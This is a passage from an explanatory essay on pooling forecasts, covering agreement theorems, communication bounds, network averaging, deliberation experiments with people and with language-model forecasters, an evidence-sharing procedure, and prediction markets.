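The coins cause trouble because neither result is of any use without the other. Two independent tests of the same claim are different. The table gives the expected Brier score of someone who starts at 50% and sees none, one or both of the pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | None | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent tests, each right 80% of the time | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
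| Two fair coins, for the claim that they match | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

The second test improves the score by less than the first, while the second coin provides all of the improvement. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) call evidence like the tests substitutes and evidence like the coins complements. They prove that if people's evidence consists of substitutes, people who agree are also accurate, meaning that their credence is close to what it would be if they shared everything they know. The condition is strict, because each person's evidence must be no more useful to someone who has the other's than to someone who doesn't, and this must stay true however the conversation narrows down what each of them saw.

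Their guarantee for near-agreement is loose. If a quarter of the expected squared difference between the two credences is at most ε, the expected squared distance of each from the fully informed credence is at most

10 × ε^(1/3)

The two people would have to agree to within about 0.006 points to guarantee a typical error of at most 10 percentage points this way. If the condition on substitutes fails by a small amount δ, the bound rises by δ. The proof also gives some reason to expect agreement to last, since people who are accurate can't later move far apart. Without substitutes, two people can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply.

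Kong and Schoenebeck get a tighter result for conditionally independent evidence. They measure how much information each person's private evidence would add for someone who has heard the whole conversation. If it is at most ε for each of n people, then all their evidence together would add at most nε. The matching coins are not conditionally independent. They are independent of each other, but once you know whether they match, seeing one reveals the other.

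If the evidence is conditionally independent and people state exact probabilities, one exchange is enough for them to agree. The listener can combine the two probabilities using upco, corrected for the prior, and the first speaker can then adopt the listener's answer. The results on approximate agreement matter when people round their numbers or stop early.

### How long agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether the conversation might be too long for real people. For two people with a common prior to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most

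1 ÷ (δε²) messages

Two people need at most 64 messages to agree within 25 percentage points three times out of four. They need at most 1,000 to agree within 10 points nine times out of ten, and at most 8,000 to agree within 5 points 19 times out of 20. These limits don't depend on how much the two people know.

To prove this, Aaronson tracks the average square of the latest listener's credence over all possible states. Evidence spreads credences towards 0% and 100%, which raises this average. As long as the two people disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so the disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

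The messages can be very short. Aaronson gets a limit of the same form, with a much larger constant, when each person says only whether their probability is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an outsider who has heard the conversation. Aaronson also shows that people with limited computing power can imitate perfect reasoners. The computation required doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for agreement within 10 points, that exponent is at least about a million, and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

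Quick agreement can also lead to bad decisions. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study two people who share a goal and want to choose the best action. They construct cases in which the two immediately agree on an action whose expected value is only 2^(−c/2) out of a maximum of 1, where c is the number of bits in the shortest ideal conversation. If that conversation would take ten bits, the expected value of the action they agree on is 1/32.

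Bedaywi and colleagues prove that the two people do at least this well if their agreement is lasting, meaning that the action would never change if they continued. But reaching lasting agreement can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of different observations each person might have made. Stating the observation directly would take exponentially fewer bits, since ten bits can identify one of about a thousand possibilities.

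Their alternative is to design a conversation around the decision. If a short, useful conversation exists, their algorithm can find one in a reasonable time that is nearly as useful, though it may be exponentially longer than the ideal. The algorithm needs a full description of what each participant might observe and how good each action would then be, which is available for a swarm of drones but rarely for a panel of forecasters.

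### Protocols without perfect reasoners

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the common prior with a long record of cases. Every day, two parties see different information about a new case. One might be a doctor who notices a patient's mood, and the other a model trained on medical records. They take turns predicting the outcome, each seeing the other's latest prediction, and then learn what happened.

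Each party has to learn from its own record. On the days when the model said 60% and the doctor then answered 70%, no rule from a chosen set, using only the doctor's information, should have predicted the outcomes better than the doctor did. The same has to hold for every other pair of predictions, and for the model too.

The second condition is that whenever a rule that uses both parties' information beats a constant prediction, some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat it, if only slightly. Matching coins fail this condition, because knowing only one coin doesn't improve on a constant prediction of 50%. When these conditions hold, the final predictions become about as accurate as the best rule in a chosen set of rules that use both parties' information.

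Collina and colleagues also use their method to prove that once perfect reasoners with a common prior agree, their estimates are at least as accurate as the best linear function of all their information, whatever the prior. This holds even for the matching coins, but only because the best linear function of the two results is also a constant 50%.

The method suits weather forecasts or diagnoses, where outcomes arrive daily. It gives little help with a single question about the next thirty years.

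If people start from different priors, they may need far more messages. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers N people who first talk until they have a common prior and then continue as in Aaronson's process. The limit on the number of messages is of the order of

N²D + N⁷ ÷ (δε)²

where D is the number of possible states. Twenty yes-or-no facts already give about a million states, so the limit now depends heavily on how much there is to know.

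### Passing predictions through a network

In many organizations, people see only a few colleagues' forecasts and pass on their own. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies chains and networks that work this way. Each member fits a linear regression to their own data and the predictions they receive, then passes on a prediction.

The order in which members share their predictions can determine whether they combine their evidence. In one of their examples, two members predict y. The first sees x₁, which is unrelated to y, and the second sees x₂ = y − x₁. Adding the two numbers would give y exactly. But x₁ is useless on its own, so the first member sends a constant prediction and the second never learns x₁. If y and x₁ both have a variance of 1, the second member's mean squared error is 1/2. If the second member goes first instead, they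 predict x₂/2, and the first can double that and add x₁ to get y with zero error.

A long enough chain solves the problem in general. If every M consecutive members together see all the data, the last member of a chain of length D has an error at most on the order of M/√D above that of the best linear rule, so quadrupling the chain's length halves this bound.

Adding people without lengthening the chain doesn't guarantee any improvement. Kearns and colleagues prove that when everyone reports once to a central person, as in an ordinary survey of forecasters, that person's error can stay well above zero even if a linear rule using all the data would be perfect.

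### The assumptions applied to real forecasters

Aumann took the idea of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admits that people who respect each other often disagree strongly, which might count against this view, but the evidence isn't conclusive because they may also suspect each other of systematic biases. Aaronson adds that any experience that gave two people different priors can be treated as evidence, and removing it leaves them with an earlier prior in common. That is a reason to be less attached to one's own starting point, but two forecasters still wouldn't know what their common prior is.

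They also need to know what the other could have seen. Aumann gives an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every value is equally likely. One person has seen three heads and one tail, and says 67% for the next toss. The other says 33%. How far the first person should move depends on how many tosses are behind the second number:

| Tosses behind the report of 33% | Heads among them | First person's new probability |
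|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 57% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 33 | 35% |

A perfect reasoner would have a prior over the number of tosses and could still reach agreement after further exchanges. Most people couldn't do that calculation even for a coin. Neyman points out that in practice people lack a complete model of how their evidence is related. According to the LessWrong review, someone who hears a colleague's new number usually has no idea what it implies about the colleague's evidence. Stating the number of tosses would solve the problem.

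Reports must also be honest, and the listener must believe that they are. Suppose Ann and Bob start at 50% and have independent evidence worth 4 to 1 each, but Ann exaggerates by reporting 94% instead of 80%. Bob treats her number as evidence worth 16 to 1 and moves to 98%, although their combined evidence supports only 94%. Traders in a market also announce their beliefs by trading, and they have money at stake.

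Aaronson proves a result that forecasters can use to check how close they are to ideal reasoners. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. If they are perfect reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict whether it will be above or below hers. Most people in her place would expect him to go up to 10% or 15% at most. People who expect that are assuming that the other person has a different prior or won't treat their number as evidence, so there is no reason to think that exchanging estimates repeatedly will combine what the two know.

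### Repeated averaging

People who can't infer each other's evidence from the probabilities they exchange may just move their probabilities closer together. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, everyone repeatedly replaces their probability with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' probabilities, using the same weights each time. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, and gives some weight to their own probability, they all converge on the same one.

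That number is a weighted average of the opinions they started with, so it has all the problems of an average. The network can also add a new distortion. Take the earlier example in which two readers of the same favourable report say 80%, one reader of an equally strong unfavourable report says 20%, and the right figure is 50%. Suppose each gives equal weight to themselves and to everyone they talk to:

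| Who talks to whom | Final opinion |
|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 60% |
| The other two talk only to one of the readers of the favourable report | 63% |
| The other two talk only to the reader of the unfavourable report | 54% |

The person in the middle gets a weight of 3/7 and the other two get 2/7 each, although nobody has more evidence than anyone else. The middle person's second opinion already includes the first opinions of the outer two, who count them again when they hear it. Kong and Schoenebeck call this correlation neglect, because people don't consider how their neighbours' information is connected.

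Perfect reasoners who knew who had read which report would do better in any of these networks. Suppose a reader of the favourable report is in the middle. She learns nothing from the other reader's 80%, because it comes from the same report. She multiplies her odds of 4 by the odds of 1/4 that correspond to the third person's 20%, and tells both of the others 50%.

Repeated averaging can bring a group close to the true value of a quantity when everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate. As Kearns and colleagues note, the economists Golub and Jackson studied which networks then converge on the truth. In a large group, the errors cancel if no one person keeps a substantial share of the total weight. But if the estimates share an error, repeated averaging leaves that error in place and removes the disagreement that might have revealed it.

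## Exchanging reasons and evidence

Two forecasters who both say 80% can find out whether the right figure is 80% or 94% by telling each other which report they read. Naming the evidence also lets a listener judge how strong it is. If one forecaster treats a rumour as 20-to-1 evidence and his colleague knows who made it up, she can correct him. She would learn only that he was confident if he shared just his probability.

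Sharing evidence also helps when the pieces matter only in combination, as with the matching coins. Suppose one detective knows that a thief owned a red coat, and another knows that a suspect owns one. Neither fact alone is evidence of the suspect's guilt, but if one innocent person in twenty owns a red coat, the two facts together multiply the odds of guilt by 20.

### A model of discussion

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, ask when discussion improves a majority vote between two options. They identify three ways in which a vote without discussion can waste a group's evidence:

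- Evidence that many people hold affects many votes, so it counts for too much.
- A vote based on strong evidence counts no more than a vote based on weak evidence.
- Pieces of evidence that matter only together go unused if few people or none have them all.

Averages of probabilities also have the first problem, as the k/n rule showed. The second problem is milder for averages than for votes, because a forecast of 99% pulls an average further than a forecast of 60%. The third affects both.

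In the basic model, each source of evidence gives a number, which supports the first option if it is positive and the second if it is negative. The numbers are normally distributed with a mean of +1 if the first option is right and −1 if the second is, so a number sometimes supports the wrong option. Each person adds up the numbers from the sources they have and votes accordingly. This is correct Bayesian reasoning because the options start out equally likely and each number is proportional to the log of its likelihood ratio.

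Discussion has two steps. First, each person mentions each of their sources with some probability. Then each person who didn't have a mentioned source takes it in with some probability. People may fail to take in a source because they didn't understand it or weren't listening.

With five sources and a standard deviation of 2, someone who had all the evidence would be right 87% of the time. Without discussion, the majority in a very large group is right as often if each person has more than an 87% chance of holding each source, because most people then hold all five (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). The two 87% figures match by coincidence. With discussion, people can start with a much lower chance of holding each source. If they start with each source only 20% of the time but take it in 85% of the time when they hear it, they end up with it 88% of the time, which is enough.

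### When discussion makes overcounting worse

Dietrich and Spiekermann also simulated groups of nine, and found four situations in which discussion can make the majority less accurate:

- People start with little or no evidence in common.
- People mention few of their sources but readily take in whatever they hear.
- Some sources are much easier to mention or explain than others.
- Some sources are much easier to take in than others.

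In all four, a few sources spread through the group and then influence almost every vote. The first case is easy to work out by hand. Suppose nine people each hold one private source, again with a standard deviation of 2. One of them describes hers, everyone takes it in, and nobody else says anything:

| | Before | After one source spreads | After all nine spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each listener | 69% | 76% | 93% |
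| Accuracy of the majority | 89% | 80% | 93% |
| Accuracy of the side favoured by averaged log odds | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Each listener becomes more accurate, but the group becomes less accurate because the same source now affects all nine votes. Someone who knows which source spread can restore accuracy to 93% by using the public-odds formula to count that source only once. Without that knowledge, the group would have been more accurate if its members had shared either nothing or everything.

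Widely held evidence also tends to come up more often in discussion. If each holder mentions a source 10% of the time, a source with one holder comes up in 10% of discussions, while a source with six holders comes up in 47%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that everyone should share much of what they know and that the discussion shouldn't favour some kinds of evidence over others. They don't think everyone has to speak equally, since some may have more to contribute. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this advice as a conjecture, though their simulations support it.

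Discussion is more reliable at bringing together evidence that matters only in combination. In one of their examples, a committee wants a politically moderate candidate, and each member has one noisy impression of where she stands. One member thinks she is far to the left and another thinks she is far to the right. Each would reject her, but their impressions together suggest that she is near the centre. As long as people don't forget their own evidence, discussion can't reduce the number of people who have such a combination.

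### Experiments with people

The Good Judgment Project compared sharing numbers with sharing reasons by randomly assigning forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25 (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The table gives first-year Brier scores for people without training in probability or scenarios. These scores run from 0 to 2, so they are twice as large as they would be on the scale used earlier.

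| Condition | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Seeing the numbers helped a little, and teams did much better by the end. In the first week, teams did no better than the people who saw the numbers, which makes sense if members needed time to find and share evidence. People who commented more also tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

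Some of the teams' advantage may have other causes. Teams got extra training in how to explain forecasts and criticize them constructively, and members could encourage one another. The scores are also averages of individual forecasters' scores, not scores for pooled forecasts, and a forecaster who moves towards the group average usually becomes more accurate even if the group learns nothing.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) measured the accuracy of pooled answers directly in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. They asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Afterwards, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

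Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Answering a second time without discussion reduced the error of the average by less than 3%. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident person. In a smaller repeat of the experiment, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions.

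The gain came from pooling the answers of several groups that had held separate discussions. A single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers. Discussion made answers within each group more alike but moved the groups' answers further apart, so averaging across groups could cancel some of their errors. However, the main result rests on only four questions, and the study had no condition in which people saw one another's numbers without discussing them.

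In the best-known experiment where people exchanged only numbers, by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), participants saw other people's estimates and revised their own four times. Navajas and colleagues cite it as evidence that even weak social influence can make a crowd less accurate. As with repeated averaging, a biased crowd can end up agreeing on the wrong answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* also describes this danger.

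Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed that experiment and two later ones and found that exchanging numerical estimates made the average more accurate in 61% of cases. They then ran a preregistered comparison with 4,000 people in 200 groups of 20. Half the groups discussed a question in a chatroom for three minutes. In the other half, members saw one another's estimates over several rounds. The average improved in 54% of the discussion groups and 45% of the groups that exchanged estimates, and neither figure is clearly different from 50%.

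Discussion improved the group's average 69% of the time when most members' first estimates were on the same side of that average as the truth, but only 40% of the time when most were on the other side. Which side most members started on made little difference in groups that exchanged numbers.

Becker and colleagues attribute the pattern to influential members. Groups were more likely to improve if their most talkative member had started on the same side of the group's average as the true answer, but talkative people were no more accurate than others. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the most influential person is more likely to be on the right side when most members are. A group can't check in advance whether most of its members are on the right side, because it doesn't know the answer, but it can stop one person from dominating.

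Structured methods are designed to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting this kind of influence. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates over several rounds and get anonymous feedback on what the others said. According to *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, experts' estimates often converge without becoming more accurate, and improvement seems to require feedback that includes the experts' reasons.

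Hanea and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer alone, then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They don't have to agree, but each then gives a second estimate anonymously, and a formula combines the second estimates. The researchers tested IDEA in the same tournament as the Good Judgment Project, with 150 participants in groups of about ten.

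They measured the correlation between participants' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which avoids the problem with yes-or-no questions described earlier. The correlation was effectively the same before and after discussion. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* likewise reports that discussion made the groups only slightly less independent, and that better accuracy made up for the loss. These results suggest that discussion caused little herding, but also that it passed on only part of the evidence, since people who have all the same evidence should give very similar forecasts.

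### Experiments with language models

With language models, researchers can control which evidence each forecaster sees. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* with a system called InfoDelphi. They took 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and collected up to 30 short documents for each question. They showed the most relevant half of the documents to all three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and split the rest among them. With 30 documents, each copy would see 15 shared ones and five of its own.

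Each copy made a forecast and then revised it after seeing the others' forecasts and reasons. The system combined the final forecasts by averaging their log odds, with more weight on forecasts further from 50%. The researchers also tried versions with one feature changed:

| Version | Brier score | Correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and numbers exchanged | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Numbers only | 0.211 | 70.4% |
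| No exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Reasons and numbers exchanged, all documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that private documents and shared reasons are both essential. But the full system's score of 0.178 seems to have been a lucky run. Over three runs, it averaged 0.189 (standard deviation 0.009), almost the same as the 0.193 for the version in which every copy saw every document. These results therefore don't show that splitting up the documents helped.

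The evidence for exchanging reasons is better. Without any exchange, the average score over three runs was 0.208, and the full system improved on that by 0.019. The improvement was 0.021 with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.005 with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The numbers-only version ran just once with GPT-5.4-mini, but its score was worse than the full system's average by more than twice the spread between runs.

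Some of the documents may have revealed the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question was whether investors had committed more than $1.8 billion to a sale of digital tokens. One copy's forecast was 86%, because its documents described huge demand. The other two gave forecasts of 12% and 3%, citing a reported total of $1.39 billion. After receiving their reasons, the first copy lowered its forecast to 11%. But one of the others had also cited a Polymarket page showing that the question had already resolved "no". Passing on a leaked answer makes exchanging reasons look more useful than it would be for a real forecast.

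Exchanging reasons can also correct a mistake that every forecaster has made. When asked whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 28 November 2025, all three copies gave a probability of at least 93%, although they knew it had come out on 18 November. They had misread the question as asking whether it would be out by the 28th. After seeing one another's reasons, they all moved to 3%. Averaging or extremizing their first forecasts would not have corrected the mistake.

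On another question, discussion made an error worse. The copies all gave a 98% probability that Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, citing different reports of the same strikes in June. They then took one another's agreement as further support and moved to at least 99.5%. The question resolved "no", probably because its rules didn't count the June strikes. Tracing the reports to the same event would have shown that they weren't separate evidence.

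Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested groups of three models on 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others of three copies of one model. The models made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The table gives the log score of each group's median:

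| Group | Information supplied | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models with the same information improved by about 4%, while groups of copies of one model didn't improve. The p-value for that improvement was 0.017, which is weaker evidence as one of four tests than it would be alone, and it narrowly misses the usual stricter threshold for four tests, 0.0125. The contrast between the two kinds of group is somewhat more convincing. When all members had the same information, the groups' changes differed by 0.040, roughly two and a half standard errors if we treat the changes as independent.

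The experiment couldn't really test whether discussion pools evidence, because the supplied information was of little use. Models that received it, as short summaries of comments by Metaculus users, did not forecast significantly better than models that received none. The gain for different models may have come from correcting one another's mistakes, which copies of one model are more likely to share. The experiment also had no numbers-only condition, so we can't tell how much the reasons contributed.

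### Whether numbers can add information

Li and colleagues argue that exchanging only numbers can never add information about the outcome. They rely on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else. In their argument, an agent produces its first forecast from its evidence and each later forecast from the one before, so no forecast can contain more information about the outcome than the previous one.

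An agent's second forecast also depends on the other agents' first forecasts, which depend on evidence that the agent hasn't seen. In the earlier example of two independent tests, exchanging forecasts once is enough for both forecasters to reach the probability that their combined evidence supports.

The theorem implies that no exchange, whether of reasons or numbers, can give the group more information than its members' evidence contains in total. If all the agents have the same evidence and interpret it perfectly, neither kind of exchange can help.

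The experiment shows only that these models didn't benefit from one another's numbers. That isn't surprising, since an agent that sees just "12%" can't tell whether another agent has found the exact sales figure or is guessing.

### A procedure for sharing evidence

The following procedure combines the structure of IDEA with the methods for tracing evidence described earlier:

1. Agree on exactly what the question means, including dates and what would count as a "yes".
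2. Have everyone write down a probability privately, along with their starting probability and what they would say based only on the sources that everyone has.
3. Have everyone list their evidence, with the original source of each item and a rough likelihood ratio. Merge the lists into one table and combine items that come from the same source.
4. Discuss every item on the table, beginning with those that only one person listed, because these are the least likely to come up otherwise. Ask whether any items mean something different when taken together.
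5. Have everyone give a new probability privately and anonymously, without pressure to agree.
6. Combine the new probabilities, usually with the geometric mean of the odds.

A large group can split into several small ones that go through steps 3 to 5 separately, as in the Buenos Aires experiment. This limits the influence of any one talkative person. But the small groups may still have read the same sources, so the combiner should compare their tables before treating their answers as independent.

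The last step uses a plain average because the remaining differences should mostly reflect how people interpret the same evidence. Extremizing would count that evidence again. For the two forecasters who each go from 50% to 80% on independent evidence, extremizing with a factor of 2 correctly gives 94% before they talk. After they share their evidence, both say 94%, and extremizing with the same factor would give 99.6%, as if they had four pieces of evidence instead of two.

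If someone has evidence they can't share, such as a confidential document, the group can use the public-odds formula instead. The public odds should include everything that came out in the discussion. If the discussion was incomplete in ways nobody can trace, slight extremizing may still help, but the group should choose the factor using a record of forecasts made after similar discussions.

The first estimates are worth keeping to check the result of the discussion. If the evidence table suggests that two people's evidence was independent, multiplying their first odds and correcting for the prior should give roughly the odds they reach after talking. If the two results are far apart, the pair may have found an overlap or a mistake, or one person may have given way to the other.

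## Using market prices in place of averaged opinions

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People often read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Someone with private evidence for the event buys contracts while they look cheap, which raises the price. Other traders can infer from the rise that somebody probably has such evidence, even though nobody has described it. Exaggerating the evidence costs a trader money, because the trader pays more for a contract than it is worth.

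### One trade with an automated market maker

In a market, informed people need someone to trade with. If two perfect reasoners have a common prior, neither should want to bet against the other, because each would treat the other's offer as evidence. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, notes that no one would trade without a source of profits. The economist Robin Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and is expected to lose a limited amount of money. Ostrovsky lists Ford, Chevron and General Electric among the companies with markets of this kind.

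Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a version based on the log score. A trader who moves the price receives

b × ln(new probability of what happened ÷ old probability of what happened)

where b sets the size of the stakes. In practice she does this by buying contracts, and every b contracts she buys add 1 to the log odds of the price.

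Suppose b is $100, the price starts at 50%, and Ann has evidence worth 4 to 1 in favour. She puts the probability at 80%, so she buys until the price reaches 80 cents. That takes 139 contracts, which cost her $92, or 66 cents each on average. She makes $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $19. If she stopped earlier she would miss some profit, and if she kept buying she would pay more than 80 cents for contracts she values at 80 cents.

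Bob then arrives with independent evidence, also worth 4 to 1. If he works out from the price what Ann must have seen, he raises his probability to 94% and buys another 139 contracts at an average of 88 cents each, which moves the price to the correct value of 94%. If he had read the same report as Ann and knew it, he would correctly have left the price at 80%.

If the event happens, the market maker loses $63 to the two of them. Its loss on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50% cannot exceed b × ln 2, here $69. A larger b offers traders more profit but requires more money to move the price. With only $10 to spend, Ann could have raised the price to just 55%.

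### Traders who ignore the price

If Bob ignores what he could learn from Ann's trade, his estimate of 80% matches the price, so he doesn't trade. The price stays at 80% whether or not their evidence is independent.

The same thing happens in ordinary markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, study traders with fixed beliefs who care about percentage changes in their wealth (economists call this log utility). A trader with wealth y and belief q wants to buy

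y × (q − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price)) contracts

A negative number means selling. Purchases and sales balance only when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. The price is therefore a linear pool, with the same faults as any other.

A market price has one advantage over an ordinary average, which is that its weights change with experience. Suppose two traders have $100 each and believe 80% and 20%, so the price is 50%. By the formula, the first buys 120 contracts from the second. If the event happens, they have $160 and $40, and the first trader has four times as much influence as the second on the next price. Each trader's wealth is multiplied in proportion to the probability he or she gave to what happened, so the market makes Raiffa's adjustment to the weights automatically.

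Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, shows that the price needn't be an average belief at all. His traders care only about expected profit, so each stakes a whole budget on one side. At a price of 30 cents, a contract on the event costs 30 cents and one against it costs 70. The market needs equal numbers of both, so 30% of the money must be on the event. A price of 30% then means only that people with 30% of the money think the probability is higher than that. All of these groups would produce it:

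| Belief of traders with 30% of the money | Belief of the rest | Average belief, weighted by money |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 34% |
| 100% | 25% | 47.5% |

If the price is π, the average belief can be anywhere between π² and 2π − π², so a price of 30% allows an average between 9% and 51%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that few people bet everything they have. With more ordinary attitudes to risk, and beliefs spread over ten percentage points, they find that the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average belief.

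Manski also proves that the price stays the same if traders only move part of the way towards it. Someone who believes 80%, sees a price of 60% and compromises on 70% still wants to buy. To improve the price, traders have to combine the evidence behind it with their own, as Bob did.

### Traders who learn from the price

Ostrovsky studies traders who do reason this way. They have a common prior, each knows part of the truth, and they may hide what they know if that is more profitable. He proves that the price still converges on the value their combined evidence supports as trading nears its end, provided the contract is what he calls separable.

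A contract is not separable if, for some prior, every trader would always value it at the same amount, although it might be worth something else. The contract on whether the earlier coins match is an example, because both people always value it at 50 cents and so never have a reason to trade. Ostrovsky shows that for every contract that is not separable, the market can fail under some prior.

His proof for separable contracts follows the beliefs of an outsider who watches the trading. Those beliefs must eventually settle. Suppose they settled while the outsider still thought the contract could have either of two values. Separability means that some trader could then expect to profit by moving the price, and that this profit wouldn't shrink towards zero as trading went on. If the trader never took it, that would contradict the assumption that traders maximize profit.

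Many useful contracts are separable. One kind is a contract whose value is the sum of what the traders know, as with the company whose three managers each know one division's profit. Another is a contract that pays if such a sum exceeds some threshold.

The theorem gives little indication of how quickly the price becomes accurate. Ostrovsky cites earlier work showing that if the evidence is conditionally independent, no strategy is better for traders using Hanson's market maker than trading on their true beliefs immediately. With other kinds of evidence, traders can profit by waiting or misleading others, and there may be no fixed number of trades after which the price is exactly right.

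The result also depends on what traders know and how they feel about uncertainty. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in traders' private information can make a separable contract non-separable. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that even separable contracts can fail when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike uncertainty about the odds. In that case, the market maker's starting price affects how much evidence the final price reflects, and an experiment confirmed this.

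### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, experimenters can choose what each trader knows and check whether the price reflects all of it. Plott and Sunder (1983), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran eleven markets with eight or twelve traders each. The payoffs depended on which of three states was true. The experimenters ruled out one false state for half the traders and the other false state for the rest, so the traders' combined information identified the true state.

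Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490, and is actually worth 50. Traders who know that it isn't worth 240 expect it to be worth 270, and traders who know that it isn't worth 490 expect 145. If nobody learns from the trading, the price is about 270. But anyone who knew that the asset wasn't worth 50 would have paid up to 365. When no such bids appear, careful traders can infer that nobody has ruled out 50, so the asset must be worth 50.

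Prices came close to the fully informed value when the asset paid every trader the same amount, or when each state had its own contract. They didn't when a single asset paid different traders different amounts. In that case a high bid might reflect either good news or a high personal payoff, so traders could learn less from it.

These successes came from only five markets. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) reports a preregistered replication with 144 people and four times as much data, which failed to reproduce them. One contract was worth 230 to the traders who valued it most if state X was true, and nothing otherwise. The last time X was true, the contract's average price was 215 in the original experiment but only 98 in the replication. In the replication's final round with this contract, people paid 78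 for it even though X was false. Overall, prices were slightly closer to what traders would have paid based on their own clues alone than to the fully informed value.

The same team later found that a design combining features of the original ones did work. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, they conclude that markets combine evidence only in limited circumstances.

### Markets against polls

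In a Good Judgment Project experiment reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than market prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%.

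According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison left out the superforecasters, so their skill doesn't explain the result. The traders competed for rankings rather than money, and Atanasov leaves open whether a large market with real money would do better.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, collected both kinds of forecast from the same people. Each time one of 535 traders placed an order, he or she first had to state a probability. The table shows Brier scores for 113 questions, on the scale from 0 to 2:

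| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Latest 20% of stated probabilities only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized from 50% by a factor of 2 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the extremized figure | 0.210 |

Most of the improvement over the simple mean came from dropping old forecasts and giving more weight to accurate people, both of which a market does automatically. The difference between the extremized figure and the price could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The average of the two beat the price much more consistently, on 85% of the questions (p = 0.004), so the stated probabilities contained information that the price did not reflect. However, the traders could see the price when they stated their probabilities, and a separate poll of people who had never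 seen it might have done worse.

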